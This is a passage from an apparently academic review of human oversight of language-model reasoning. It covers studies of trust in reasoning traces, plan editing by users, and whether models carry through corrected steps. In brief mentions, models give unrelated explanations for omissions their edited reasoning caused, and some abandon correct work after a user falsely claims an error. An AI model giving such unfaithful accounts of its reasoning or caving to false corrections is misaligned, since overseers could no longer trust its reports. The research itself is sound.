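| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 21 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted 75.0% of the right answers, compared with 60.4% in the answer-only group. They accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate (54.0% versus 54.2%), so they were better at telling right from wrong but no better at catching errors. For the full trace, these results don't support the abstract's claim that reasoning traces increase acceptance of answers whether or not they are correct. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the full trace.

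The explanation that argued only for the answer fits the claim better. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. Explanations that argued both sides were the most promising, since they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 points and still raised acceptance of right ones. But each rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of 4 or 7 points could easily be due to chance.

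Participants were also asked whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, and their responses give clearer evidence of persuasion. When they said a full trace had helped, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged only 56% of the answers correctly. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The explanation arguing for the answer received the most "yes" responses (83%, compared with 57% for the trace), although another model had written it after the fact.

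Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied errors within the reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one case, made up of a picture and description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it and a moral verdict. Some chains of reasoning were sound, and these served as the control. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. Everyone saw some reasoning, so the study didn't test what happens when people see none.

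| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | … when the verdict matched the benchmark | … when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

The first row gives the false alarm rate, which is the share of people who reported an error in sound reasoning, and the other rows give detection rates. Compared with sound reasoning, a contradiction raised the share of people reporting an error by about 54 percentage points, but a missing step raised it by only 24. The benchmark's verdicts reflect what most of its annotators thought. When the model reached the opposite verdict, people reported errors more often in every condition, including when the reasoning was sound. The gap between detection and false alarms changed little for contradictions and invented details,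 and shrank for missing steps. An unwelcome verdict seems to have made people more willing to report errors but no better at detecting them.

People also reported errors less often when the model wrote that things were "clear" or "without doubt" (40.5%) than when the wording was neutral (47.0%). These percentages appear to include the sound chains, so part of the fall may be a drop in false alarms, but the fall was largest for chains with a missing step. People's agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model hardly changed.

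Park and colleagues also examined unedited reasoning from six models and found a missing step in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. Contradictions and invented details were far less common. GPT-5.2 classified the chains, and human reviewers mostly agreed with it. If these figures are right, the most common kind of error is also the one people are least likely to notice. The missing "twice daily" in the dose example is an error of this kind.

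At these rates, false alarms can outnumber real finds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps contain a contradiction and the rest are sound. Readers who performed like those in the study would catch about 35 of the faulty steps and wrongly flag about 147 of the sound ones, so about four out of five flags would be false.

### Which displays give readers something to check

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the readers could check different things. The undergraduates could do school mathematics and had every figure they needed on the screen. People judging the engineering problems mostly couldn't work out the answer, so they had to rely on how convincing the reasoning seemed. People reviewing the agents' work could look things up, but they couldn't tell from the screen whether an agent had made a mistake by overlooking a source.

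A display is therefore more useful when it shows a claim next to information that doesn't come from the model's account. The invented examples below show how the designs might present the faulty dose chain.

| Display | What the pharmacist sees | What there is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Extract the dose, convert it, compare it with the limit | Whether the steps make sense, which they do |
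| Ticked requirement | "Dose found in the report", with a green tick | Nothing, unless the tick links to the report |
| Value beside its source | "250 mg" next to the sentence "250 mg twice daily" | A mismatch on the same screen |
| Stated assumption | "The stated dose is the daily total" | A specific claim to compare with the report |
| Argument against the answer | "The report may give the amount per dose, not per day" | A possible error and where to look for it |

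The flowchart and the bare tick make the answer look well reasoned whether or not it is right. The other three can help the pharmacist discover that it is wrong, but only one shows the error directly. With a stated assumption or an opposing argument, the pharmacist still has to check the report. Opposing arguments can also be generic. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the answer was right, and the argument against it only listed mistakes someone might make in such a calculation.

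Even good evidence doesn't guarantee that people will notice an error. In the third agent study, the specification linked requirements and assumptions to the record, but people still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. The links led to what the agent had looked at, so they were little help when the problem was something it had ignored.

People may need a display that shows when a step is missing. If the extraction step had separate boxes for the amount and the frequency, the missing "twice daily" would leave an empty box. None of these studies tested this on people, but Park and colleagues found something similar when models did the checking. When asked a general question about errors, a model caught 31% of the missing steps. With a prompt that described the types of error, it caught 79%, with the same false alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed only at missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the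 model also flagged half of the sound chains.

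## When user edits repair a plan and when they damage it

The plan-editor user studies described earlier didn't measure how often people spoil a correct step, which is f in the accounting formula. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the best evidence on this, because it gave participants both faulty and correct plans and let only some participants edit them.

### The experiment

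The 248 participants were online crowd workers. Each did six everyday tasks with a GPT-3.5 Turbo agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers divided participants into four groups. One let the agent plan and act alone, one could edit only the plan, one could step in only during execution, and one could do both.

Each plan had numbered main steps with details underneath. People who could edit the plan could reword a step, add one, delete one along with its details, or split a main step in two. Splitting mattered because the agent turned each main step into a single action, such as one bank transfer, so if a step called for two actions, the agent could leave one out.

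During execution, the agent proposed an action for each main step. People who could step in approved it, commented on it to get a new proposal, or chose an action and filled in the details themselves. They could also comment on the result and have the agent try again, but they couldn't go back and change the plan.

The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5. A 5 covered the whole task in full detail, a 4 had missing or wrong details, a 3 had a step that pointed to the wrong action, a 2 had two actions in one step, and a 1 left out part of the task. Execution accuracy was the share of runs that ended with the correct result, ignoring harmless extras such as an additional flight search. Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a lower-rated one. The researchers similarly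 compared participants' trust in the execution with whether the result was correct.

### Results on the six tasks

The last four columns give execution accuracy.

| Task | Plan supplied | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
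| 3. Book a TV repair | Unnecessary last step | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement had a significant effect on accuracy overall. On single tasks, however, involvement sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

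In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one main step, but the step allowed only one action, so the agent made only the purchase. Every run with an unedited plan failed, even when people could override the agent's actions, because they had no way to add the missing sale. Splitting the step before execution solved the problem, but only about one in nine people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions.

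The alarm task called for a 7:30 a.m. alarm every weekday, with Thursday's moved to 8 p.m. The supplied plan was correct. Accuracy was 95% without user involvement, but 75% among people who could edit only the plan and 82% among those who could also step in during execution. When the researchers excluded runs in which edits had lowered the plan's rating, accuracy in the planning-only group was 94%, so damaged plans explain nearly all of that group's loss.

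The trip plan was also correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent made that mistake during execution, so people editing the plan beforehand had nothing to correct. Letting people step in during execution raised accuracy from 3–6% to 22–23%, but more than three in four of those who could have changed the choice still ended up with the wrong trip.

### How often edits did damage

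He et al. don't report how many correct plans people spoiled, but their counts allow an estimate. The 121 people who could edit received three correct plans each, 363 in all. Across the experiment, 717 plans had the top rating when the agent carried them out. Of these, 381 were correct plans given to people who couldn't edit, and the other 336 came from people who could, 27 fewer than the number of correct plans they had received.

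More than 27 plans must have been damaged if edits also raised some faulty plans to the top rating. In the currency task, the average rating rose by 0.3 in one editing group and 0.4 in the other, as expected if about 14 plans went from a rating of 2 to 5. About 14 people in these groups also got the right result. Adding these 14 to the 27 gives roughly 41 damaged plans, or 11% of the correct ones.

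This rough estimate of f may be too low. People may have fully repaired a few of the credit card or TV repair plans, although the average ratings of both fell slightly. The researchers also excluded four participants who each produced more than three low-quality plans.

The paper doesn't report which kinds of edit damaged plans, but deletion is a plausible cause. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times, though only the TV repair plan had a step that needed deleting. Deleting a main step also removed the details under it, and some participants asked for an undo button.

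At the currency task's rates, with f at 11% and a repair rate of 12%, editing would break even only if almost half of all plans were faulty. In the tests of AMBIPOM described earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans out of 200 and GPT-5 mini wrote 5. If people repaired and damaged those plans at the same rates, accuracy would fall by about 5 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10 for GPT-5 mini. The loss is larger for the better planner because fewer of its plans are faulty. Plans in the currency task and AMBIPOM had different formats, so these figures illustrate the risk and don't predict what AMBIPOM's users would do.

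### Trust and mental load

Calibrated trust in the plans averaged 50% or 51% in all four groups. Half of the plans were faulty, so someone who trusted every unedited plan would also score 50%, and most people came close to doing that. In the group with no involvement, people trusted 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the faulty ones. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

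Not all of this trust was misplaced. The credit card plan counted as faulty, but the agent still succeeded with it 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency plan, which never worked, though 80–89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

Editing the plan didn't improve trust calibration overall, and in the alarm task it made calibration worse. Calibrated trust in that task was 94–97% among people who couldn't edit the plan and 80–90% among those who could. Some people had probably damaged a correct plan and then trusted their own version.

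People involved in planning also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people involved in execution reported more effort. One participant found planning "really challenging" and mostly kept the plans as they were because "they looked fine". People were less confident in whichever stage they took part in. He et al. treat this as a drawback, but lower confidence could be useful when people trust faulty plans as readily as correct ones.

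### Where to step in

*Plan-Then-Execute* concludes that user involvement brings more consistent benefits during execution than during planning. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building secure agents, cites the experiment but makes a stronger claim, calling human involvement "far more beneficial" during execution. It recommends that in many critical systems the agent should plan alone and the user should step in as it acts.

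The results don't support such a strong recommendation. People who could step in only during execution averaged 53% accuracy, compared with 54% for no involvement. Their accuracy was lower on four tasks, the same on one and higher only on the trip. The lower results may be due to chance, but they are consistent with people sometimes replacing a correct action with a wrong one. The separate analysis of execution also left out every run in which an edit had lowered the plan's rating, so it can't show how involvement in both stages works when some edits damage the plan.

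The group involved in both stages had the highest average, partly because it damaged fewer plans. In the alarm task, its plans averaged a rating of 4.8, compared with 4.3 for the planning-only group, although both groups used the same editor and edited before the run began. Perhaps people who had stepped in during earlier tasks had learned how the agent turned steps into actions. The difference may also be due to chance.

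The best time for a user to intervene depends on when a fault becomes visible and whether the user can still fix it. The merged transactions were visible in the plan, and users could separate them only at that stage. The wrong itinerary appeared only during the run. Asking users to edit a plan that is already correct can only do harm.

The simulation also made late corrections look easier than they often are. Participants commented on results 163 times after an action had run, and the agent could try again. With a real bank account, the agent might already have bought the euros on its first attempt. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they put effort into planning so that they would have less to review and repair later, a benefit the accuracy figures don't measure.

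He and colleagues suggest a trial run in simulation, after which the person decides whether to revise the plan, the execution or neither. The trial run would show a skipped transaction in time for the person to split the step, but the person would still have to notice it. He and colleagues didn't test this idea in their experiment.

### How far the result applies

The one significant gain in accuracy from editing plans depends on an unusual rule in the software, which allowed only one action per step. Plans that put two transactions in one step failed because of this rule. An agent that could take several actions per step might have completed both without a user's edit. The rule may also have caused some of the damage from edits, since an edit that made sense to a person could still break the required format.

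Participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, and they lost no money if a transaction failed, so people handling their own finances might check more carefully. Participants who reported more experience with language models or automatic assistants didn't produce better plans or more accurate results, but experience with these tools is different from knowing a task well.

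The effects of risk and plan quality are also hard to separate in this experiment. The three tasks with faulty plans were the ones that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and all three lower-risk tasks had correct plans.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model when the study appeared. Even with plans rated 5, about a third of the runs failed, mostly on the trip. A stronger agent would probably choose fewer wrong actions, leaving less for people to correct during execution. It might also recover from a poor edit that would have caused GPT-3.5 Turbo to fail.

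### Evidence from stronger agents

Three later studies with stronger agents bear on parts of this result, though none repeats the four-group comparison. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by four models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3, to fix reported software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, change the code and test the change. The researchers removed, added or moved parts of this plan themselves, so the study shows the effects of bad plans but not how often users would write them.

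Every model succeeded less often without a plan, but removing just one necessary part of the plan often did more harm than removing all of it. GPT-5 mini did much worse without the final testing step, which it used to find and correct bad changes. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped that step anyway and did only slightly worse without it. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest losses, but they are harder to interpret because it often failed to write its tool requests in the required format.

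Adding a sensible step to a plan could also make the results worse. Developers often run a project's existing tests before changing the code, but adding this step lowered DeepSeek-V3's success rate. Liu and colleagues think the long test results distracted the model from the bug. The added step hardly affected GPT-5 mini, which already ran such tests without being told to. A user who reads only the plan can't tell which steps a model already takes on its own, so they may not be able to predict whether adding one will help.

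In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied 24 regular spreadsheet users. Each did one task with an agent that started work immediately and one with an agent that first asked questions and proposed a plan. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only ten people changed the first plan in any way, and only two edited it directly, though 14 said they liked being able to.

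The questions drew out more of what people wanted than the plan did. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and their answers gave an average of 4.1 requirements, compared with 0.7 after seeing the plan. Both agents produced similar spreadsheets. Tasks such as making a personal budget had no single right answer, so the study couldn't measure damaging edits. Asking questions first avoids one source of damage, because there is no correct plan to spoil yet, but a wrong answer can still lead to a wrong plan.

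In Felder and colleagues' study, developers using Waypoint left 56 comments and made only two direct edits to the plans. Reviewing took longer than in the agents' own plan modes, but ratings of mental load didn't differ significantly. Both conditions involved reviewing a plan, so the comparison doesn't show how much load reviewing adds.

The study also gives some indirect evidence about damage. Developers made at least one request or comment in 25 of the 32 sessions, and every resulting program passed the tests of required behaviour. If developers spoiled 11% of plans badly enough to fail the tests, all 25 programs would pass only about one time in 20, so the true rate was probably lower. However, some developers may only have asked questions, and the tests missed some faults. The agents also passed every test without a plan, so they may have been able to work around a bad one.

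People now often describe a change and leave the editing to the agent. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled work tasks they had done with AI. In the 354 tasks where the main output needed substantial revision, the AI made the changes after human feedback 75.4% of the time, and a person edited the output directly 19.2% of the time. Leaving the edit to the agent prevents some accidents, such as a person deleting the wrong step, but the person's judgement can still be wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents damage correct work after a user falsely claims that it contains a mistake, so a false alarm can damage a plan even if the user never edits it directly.

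## Whether the model follows a corrected step

A person can find and correct the wrong step and still get the old answer. Suppose a model writes all the pharmacist's steps as one reasoning trace. The pharmacist changes "250 mg" to "250 mg twice daily" and sends the trace back. The model still has the trial report, including whatever caused the original error, and may also have its earlier conclusion that the dose is within the limit. It can answer from either of these without using the correction. Carry-through, the c in the accounting formula, is the chance that the later steps and the answer change as they should.

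Researchers can test whether the model used a step by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the answer causally depends on the step, a property they call faithfulness. This is a better test than checking whether the answer agrees with the steps above it, because the model may have reached the same answer directly from the report.

### Changing one item in a rubric

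*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow edited steps, using tasks where a fixed rule turns the steps into the answer, so every edit has exactly one right result. In one task, a model grades a chemistry student's explanation of why each electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom than the one before. The model marks eight rubric items true or false, then gives a grade equal to the number of true items.

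For one student, Qwen 3 8B (8 billion parameters) marked seven rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one item to false, left the question and the student's text unchanged, and had the model write a new grade after the edited rubric. The model answered 6, which is the grade the grading rule gives. Another 7 would have meant that it had ignored the edit.

That edit introduced an error into a correct rubric, but in other edits the researchers replaced a wrong rubric with the correct one. The model had given a weaker student a grade of 6, although only two items in the correct rubric were true. When the researchers supplied that rubric, the model changed the grade to 2.

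### Consistency before and after an edit

The first of the study's two main measures needs no edit. It is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the steps it has just written:

F_ID = (1/N) · Σ 1[C(m_i) = y_i]

Here N is the number of cases, m_i is what the model wrote for case i (such as a rubric), y_i is its answer, and C is the rule that computes an answer from the steps. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The second measure also requires the new answer, y′_i, to match the edited steps, m′_i:

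F_Strong = (1/N) · Σ 1[C(m_i) = y_i and C(m′_i) = y′_i]

Somov and colleagues applied both to 12 open-weight models: six sizes of Qwen 3, three Llama 3 models, two Falcon 3 models and one Gemma 2 model. To make the comparison fair, they switched off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning, so every model went straight from the edited steps to an answer. The study therefore can't show whether a model that reasons first would follow edits more often or reconstruct its original answer from the input.

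The table gives averages over the 12 models, calculated from the published results.

| Benchmark | What the model writes before its answer | Consistent before the edit (F_ID) | Consistent after the edit | Consistent both times (F_Strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A grading rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| CRUXEval | The values of a program's variables, line by line | 46% | 30% | 23% |
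| TabFact | A query that checks a claim against a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |

Somov and colleagues report that average consistency falls by about 18 to 23 points on three of the four benchmarks when the model must also follow an edit. Averaged across all 12 models, the drop is 18 to 24 points on those three benchmarks and 7 points on the fourth, TabFact.

Part of that fall comes from the measure itself, which requires the model to pass two checks instead of one. A model that added up rubrics correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors before and after the edit, would pass both checks only 81% of the time, even if it never ignored an edit. The weaker chemistry student's case fails F_Strong even though the model followed the correction exactly, because its grade was already inconsistent before the edit. The original rubric had four true items, but the model gave a grade of 6.

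Consistency after the edit is therefore a closer measure of carry-through than F_Strong. By that measure, models did only a little worse after an edit than before on RiceChem, about 15 points worse on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, and much better on TabFact.

### When a model can answer without the steps

The results depend on whether the model needs the steps. A grader has to combine rubric items to reach a grade, and larger models did this fairly well. Qwen 3 32B gave the grade that the edited rubric implied 86% of the time. In CRUXEval, the model can skip the steps and work out the answer from the program. One example program adds one to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 becomes 4 and then 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, the output should be 14, but the model can still compute 8 from the program and the input.

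The largest model, Qwen 3 235B, was the most consistent on CRUXEval before the edit (74%) and among the least consistent after it (17%). The drop may have occurred because the model ignored false values. It solved 71% of the problems, so in most cases its steps were probably right and the edit introduced an error. Ignoring such an edit would help a user who had made it by mistake.

More worryingly, on most model and benchmark combinations, models followed edits that introduced errors more often than they followed corrections. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC. If this holds for human edits, a model is more likely to follow a person's mistake than a person's correction. However, the researchers introduced errors only where the model's steps had been right, and made corrections only where the steps had been wrong. The corrected cases were therefore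 probably harder, and a model that struggles with a case may also struggle to use a corrected rubric for it. Making both kinds of edit on the same cases would test whether case difficulty explains the difference.

Some scores may also be low because the scoring software couldn't read the model's answers. On AVeriTeC, where a claim is either supported or refuted, Qwen 3 235B was right 40% of the time with the ordinary prompt and almost never with more forceful ones. Random guessing would do better, so the software probably failed to find a verdict in many of the model's replies. Llama 3.2 3B scored zero on every TabFact measure, which also suggests a formatting problem.

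### Letting a program compute the answer

Somov and colleagues then replaced the model's last step with a small program that calculated the grade by counting the true items in the rubric. The model still filled in the rubric, but it had to pass it to the program. After an edit, the model only had to copy the edited rubric into its request to the program.

This nearly closed the gap between the two measures, leaving less than 3 points in most combinations of the eight models and four benchmarks. The exceptions were mainly small models that couldn't copy the rubric reliably. On RiceChem, the gap was still 26 points for Gemma 2 2B and 18 for Falcon 3 3B.

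The paper concludes that the original gap arose largely because models had trouble applying the rule. On CRUXEval, though, it attributes the gap to capable models bypassing the steps. The program removes both problems because it does the calculation and leaves the model no choice of answer. The experiment therefore shows that the remedy works, but not how much each problem contributed to the gap.

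Computing the answer with a program didn't make unedited runs more accurate. Average accuracy barely changed on RiceChem (28% to 29%) and fell on AVeriTeC (59% to 50%), TabFact (49% to 28%) and CRUXEval (40% to 30%). A program returns whatever the steps imply, even when they are wrong, whereas a model sometimes gets the right answer despite a faulty step. A program is therefore most useful when somebody has checked the steps.

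The value of c can greatly affect whether review helps. In the earlier invented example, the reviewer noticed 60% of wrong steps, repaired 80% of those correctly and spoiled 5% of correct steps. If c were 0.58, the RiceChem average after an edit, review would break even when about 15% of steps were wrong. If a program raised c to 1, the break-even point would fall to about 9%. The formula already assumes that every damaging edit reaches the answer, as it would with a program.

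### Prompts and preference training

Instructing the model to follow edited steps had mixed results. The researchers told the model that somebody might have altered the steps and that it should give them priority over the original input. In a stronger version of the prompt, they told it to treat the steps as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. With the stronger version, F_Strong for Qwen 3 8B rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 27% to 17% on RiceChem and rose from 26% to 35% on AVeriTeC. A developer would have to test such an instruction on each model and task.

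They also trained two models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edited steps and the other kept the original answer.

| F_Strong | Qwen 3 8B before | Qwen 3 8B after training | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 52% | 73% | 27% | 29% |
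| AVeriTeC | 31% | 29% | 26% | 29% |
| TabFact | 19% | 26% | 17% | 18% |
| CRUXEval | 30% | 37% | 22% | 34% |

The training made models better at following edits in most cases, but the paper calls the improvement substantial, which is true of only a few. On AVeriTeC, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but the model got no better at following edits. Higher accuracy after training therefore doesn't show that a model has become easier to correct.

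### Editing free-form reasoning

An ordinary reasoning trace lacks the fixed items and known rule of a rubric, so some researchers use edits whose effect is easy to recognise in the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions for which one item, in this example Albert Einstein, almost always appeared in the answer. They then inserted into the model's reasoning an instruction to leave that item out, with either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a mild one (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name), and asked the model why the item was missing.

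| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, absurd reason | Item listed, mild reason | Admitted the absurd reason | Admitted the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentence clearly affected the lists, but it was an easy edit to follow because it gave a direct instruction and the questions had no single correct answer for the model to return to. A corrected fact in the middle of a calculation gives the model less explicit guidance.

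When asked the follow-up question, models usually gave an unrelated reason for the omission, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. A user who edits a trace therefore can't find out whether the edit took effect by asking the model to explain its answer. They have to compare the answer with what the edit implies.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested edits with a predictable result. The model received a list of facts about invented words and had to follow a path through them, writing down the word it reached at each of two to six steps. The researchers replaced one of these words, deleted what came after and let the model continue. The list contained the facts needed to continue from the new word, so the researchers knew which answer should follow. Qwen3-4B reached that answer in 88.2% of 873 cases, even though the original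 facts were still in the prompt and contradicted the edited step.

The researchers compared text edits with activation patching, which copies a model's internal values from one run into another. They copied values from a run that had named a different word and left the visible text unchanged. The model gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same values in a random place. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 67.6% with text edits and 54.8% with patching.

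Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how far the original answer depended on the stated step. The model's input includes the edited word when it writes the next line, so it may use that word even if the original played little part in the computation. For the 4B model, the gap was largest on the easiest problems, falling from 20.2 points on two-step problems to 6.6 on six-step ones. A pharmacist who edits text needs the higher figure, from text editing, while a safety researcher who wants to know whether a trace reveals how a model reached its answer needs the lower one.

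These rates are well above those on Breaking the Chain's benchmarks, probably in part because the model could continue one step at a time from the edit and had no outside knowledge about the invented words to use instead. The researchers also kept only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly in the right format, which left 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller one.

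### Testing the cases that went wrong

Keeping only correct runs can change the result considerably. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) gave models arithmetic problems made up of linked steps, then replaced one intermediate value and posed the edited problem as a new task. Four GLM and DeepSeek models gave the recalculated answer between 44% and 56% of the time.

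Let A be 1 if the model answers the edited problem correctly and C be 1 if it answered the original correctly. Counting only cases with C = 1 raises the measured rate by

Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to go together. For GLM-5.3, tested on 1,000 problems, the rate was 50.7% overall and 58.1% among problems it had originally solved, a difference of 7.4 points. The other three models also had positive differences, though two of these could be due to chance.

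People mostly need to correct runs that went wrong, so a study that tests only correct runs would give users too favourable a picture of what happens after a correction. In Pan and Pan's data, GLM-5.3 gave the right answer to the edited problem in 208 of the 485 cases (43%) where its original answer had been wrong.

The models solved each edited problem from scratch, without seeing an earlier trace or answer, so many of the failures behind these low rates may have been ordinary arithmetic mistakes rather than ignored edits. GLM-5.3 succeeded 92% of the time when the problem had one editable operation and 38% of the time when it had three. Arithmetic may not explain all the failures, because two other models solved every original problem they attempted but only 12 of 20 and 9 of 17 edited ones. These samples are small, and the cause is unclear.

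### Training a model to depend on its steps

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, tried to make answers depend more on the reasoning. Their software replaces one step with an irrelevant fact on a similar subject, has the model continue from there, and measures how much less likely the original answer has become. If a is the original answer, q the question, r the original trace and r_i′ the trace after step i has been replaced, the score is

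s_i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r_i′)

A score of 0 means the replacement made no difference. A score of 1 means the original answer became about 2.7 times less likely. In one example, the question was whether happy hardcore, a fast kind of dance music, would be unusual at a funeral. All four of Qwen3-4B's reasoning steps scored 0, so they had no measurable effect on its answer.

For training, the software keeps traces with scores between 0.5 and 8, because lower scores usually mean that the model ignored the replacement, and higher scores usually mean that the text became incoherent. The model learns from the text after the replaced step so that it doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts. It also learns from the correct answers, to limit the loss of accuracy.

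Training raised the average score for all three models on all three benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.58 to 1.33 on the GSM8K mathematics problems and from 0.09 to 0.45 on StrategyQA. When the correct answers were left out of training, the score rose more, to 3.14 on GSM8K, but accuracy there fell to 39%, compared with 87% under the standard training. The paper reports no significant change in accuracy under the standard training, but its margins of error suggest a real loss for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, from 50% to 41%. The same model's accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 77% to 84%.

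LIFT's score rises when the old answer becomes less likely, whatever replaces it. A model could therefore score well by giving erratic answers whenever somebody changes a step. Carry-through requires the model to reach the answer that the correction implies, as in the tests with rubrics and invented words. Swaroop and colleagues didn't test this, so it is unknown whether their models would use a person's correction better.

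Their improvement did extend to two measures they hadn't trained for. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not transfer to another. The underlying difficulty, according to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), is that nobody has a direct record of a model's reasoning to check the measures against. A developer who cares about corrections can avoid much of this problem by testing the model's answers after realistic corrections.

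### Old text that stays in view

LIFT also measures the effect of changing a step while keeping all the later steps as they were. This effect was usually smaller than when the model continued from the change. If the last line of a trace already contains the answer, changing an earlier line may do little. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that models drew mainly on the trace's conclusion. For two Qwen3 models, accuracy with only the final line was within 2 points of accuracy with the whole trace. Replacing a trace with one written from the right evidence repaired more failures than adding better evidence beside the original trace.

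*Deep Interaction* rebuilds the trace around the user's edit. The software shortens the text before the edit, puts the edited passage in bold and removes the text after it, except for section headings. It also masks numbers so that the model is less likely to repeat the earlier calculation, and a second model can rewrite the result more clearly. The researchers compared this method with pointing out the mistake in an ordinary chat. The table shows how often the model got the targeted step right with each.

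| Model | Pointing out the mistake in chat | Rebuilding the trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 79% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 | 71% | 83% |

An automated stand-in for the user made the corrections using reference solutions, so they were better than many people's would be. The comparison also covers the whole procedure, including the rewriting, so the gain may not come from direct editing alone. *Deep Interaction* warns that the model may also follow a user's wrong correction and then justify the result.

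In *Co-FactChecker*, Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically for removing errors instead of correcting them through comments. A chat can only add text, so a wrong step stays visible to the model. Suppose L* is the lowest expected loss (a measure of how wrong the verdicts are) that the model can reach once the step is removed. If the step remains, the loss is at least L* + β, where β is greater than zero, however many comments are added. However, the proof assumes that an error left visible always does some harm, and this assumption needs evidence.

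Their experiment only modestly supports that assumption. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to check claims, and a model that could see the published fact-check played the expert. On a scale where 1 is perfect, editing the trace scored 0.28 on one dataset and 0.32 on the other, compared with 0.24 and 0.28 for chat. Both differences could be due to chance. Adding guidance to the end of the trace without removing or changing anything scored 0.26 and 0.31, so at least half of editing's small advantage over chat didn't depend on removing errors. That advantage also shrank with some larger models, which may be better at disregarding an error that somebody has pointed out.

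### Passing on only the edited data

Many of these problems arise because the model receives both the correction and something that contradicts it. A developer who splits a task into a chain can prevent this by choosing what each call receives. In the dose chain, the comparison needs only the converted dose and the limit. If the pharmacist corrects the dose to 0.5 grams a day, the next call receives "0.5" and "0.4", without the report or any earlier verdict. Editing a trace within one call, as in Vis-CoT and Hippo, doesn't separate the correction from conflicting text unless the software removes the old text and the model doesn't need the original input.

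A chain loses this advantage if each call also receives the full report or the whole conversation, as in many agent systems. A correction can also disappear when one agent summarises its work for the next, as some did in Singh and Pawar's pipeline. Even with a clean input, a model can miscalculate or rely on general knowledge, such as the usual dose of a familiar drug.

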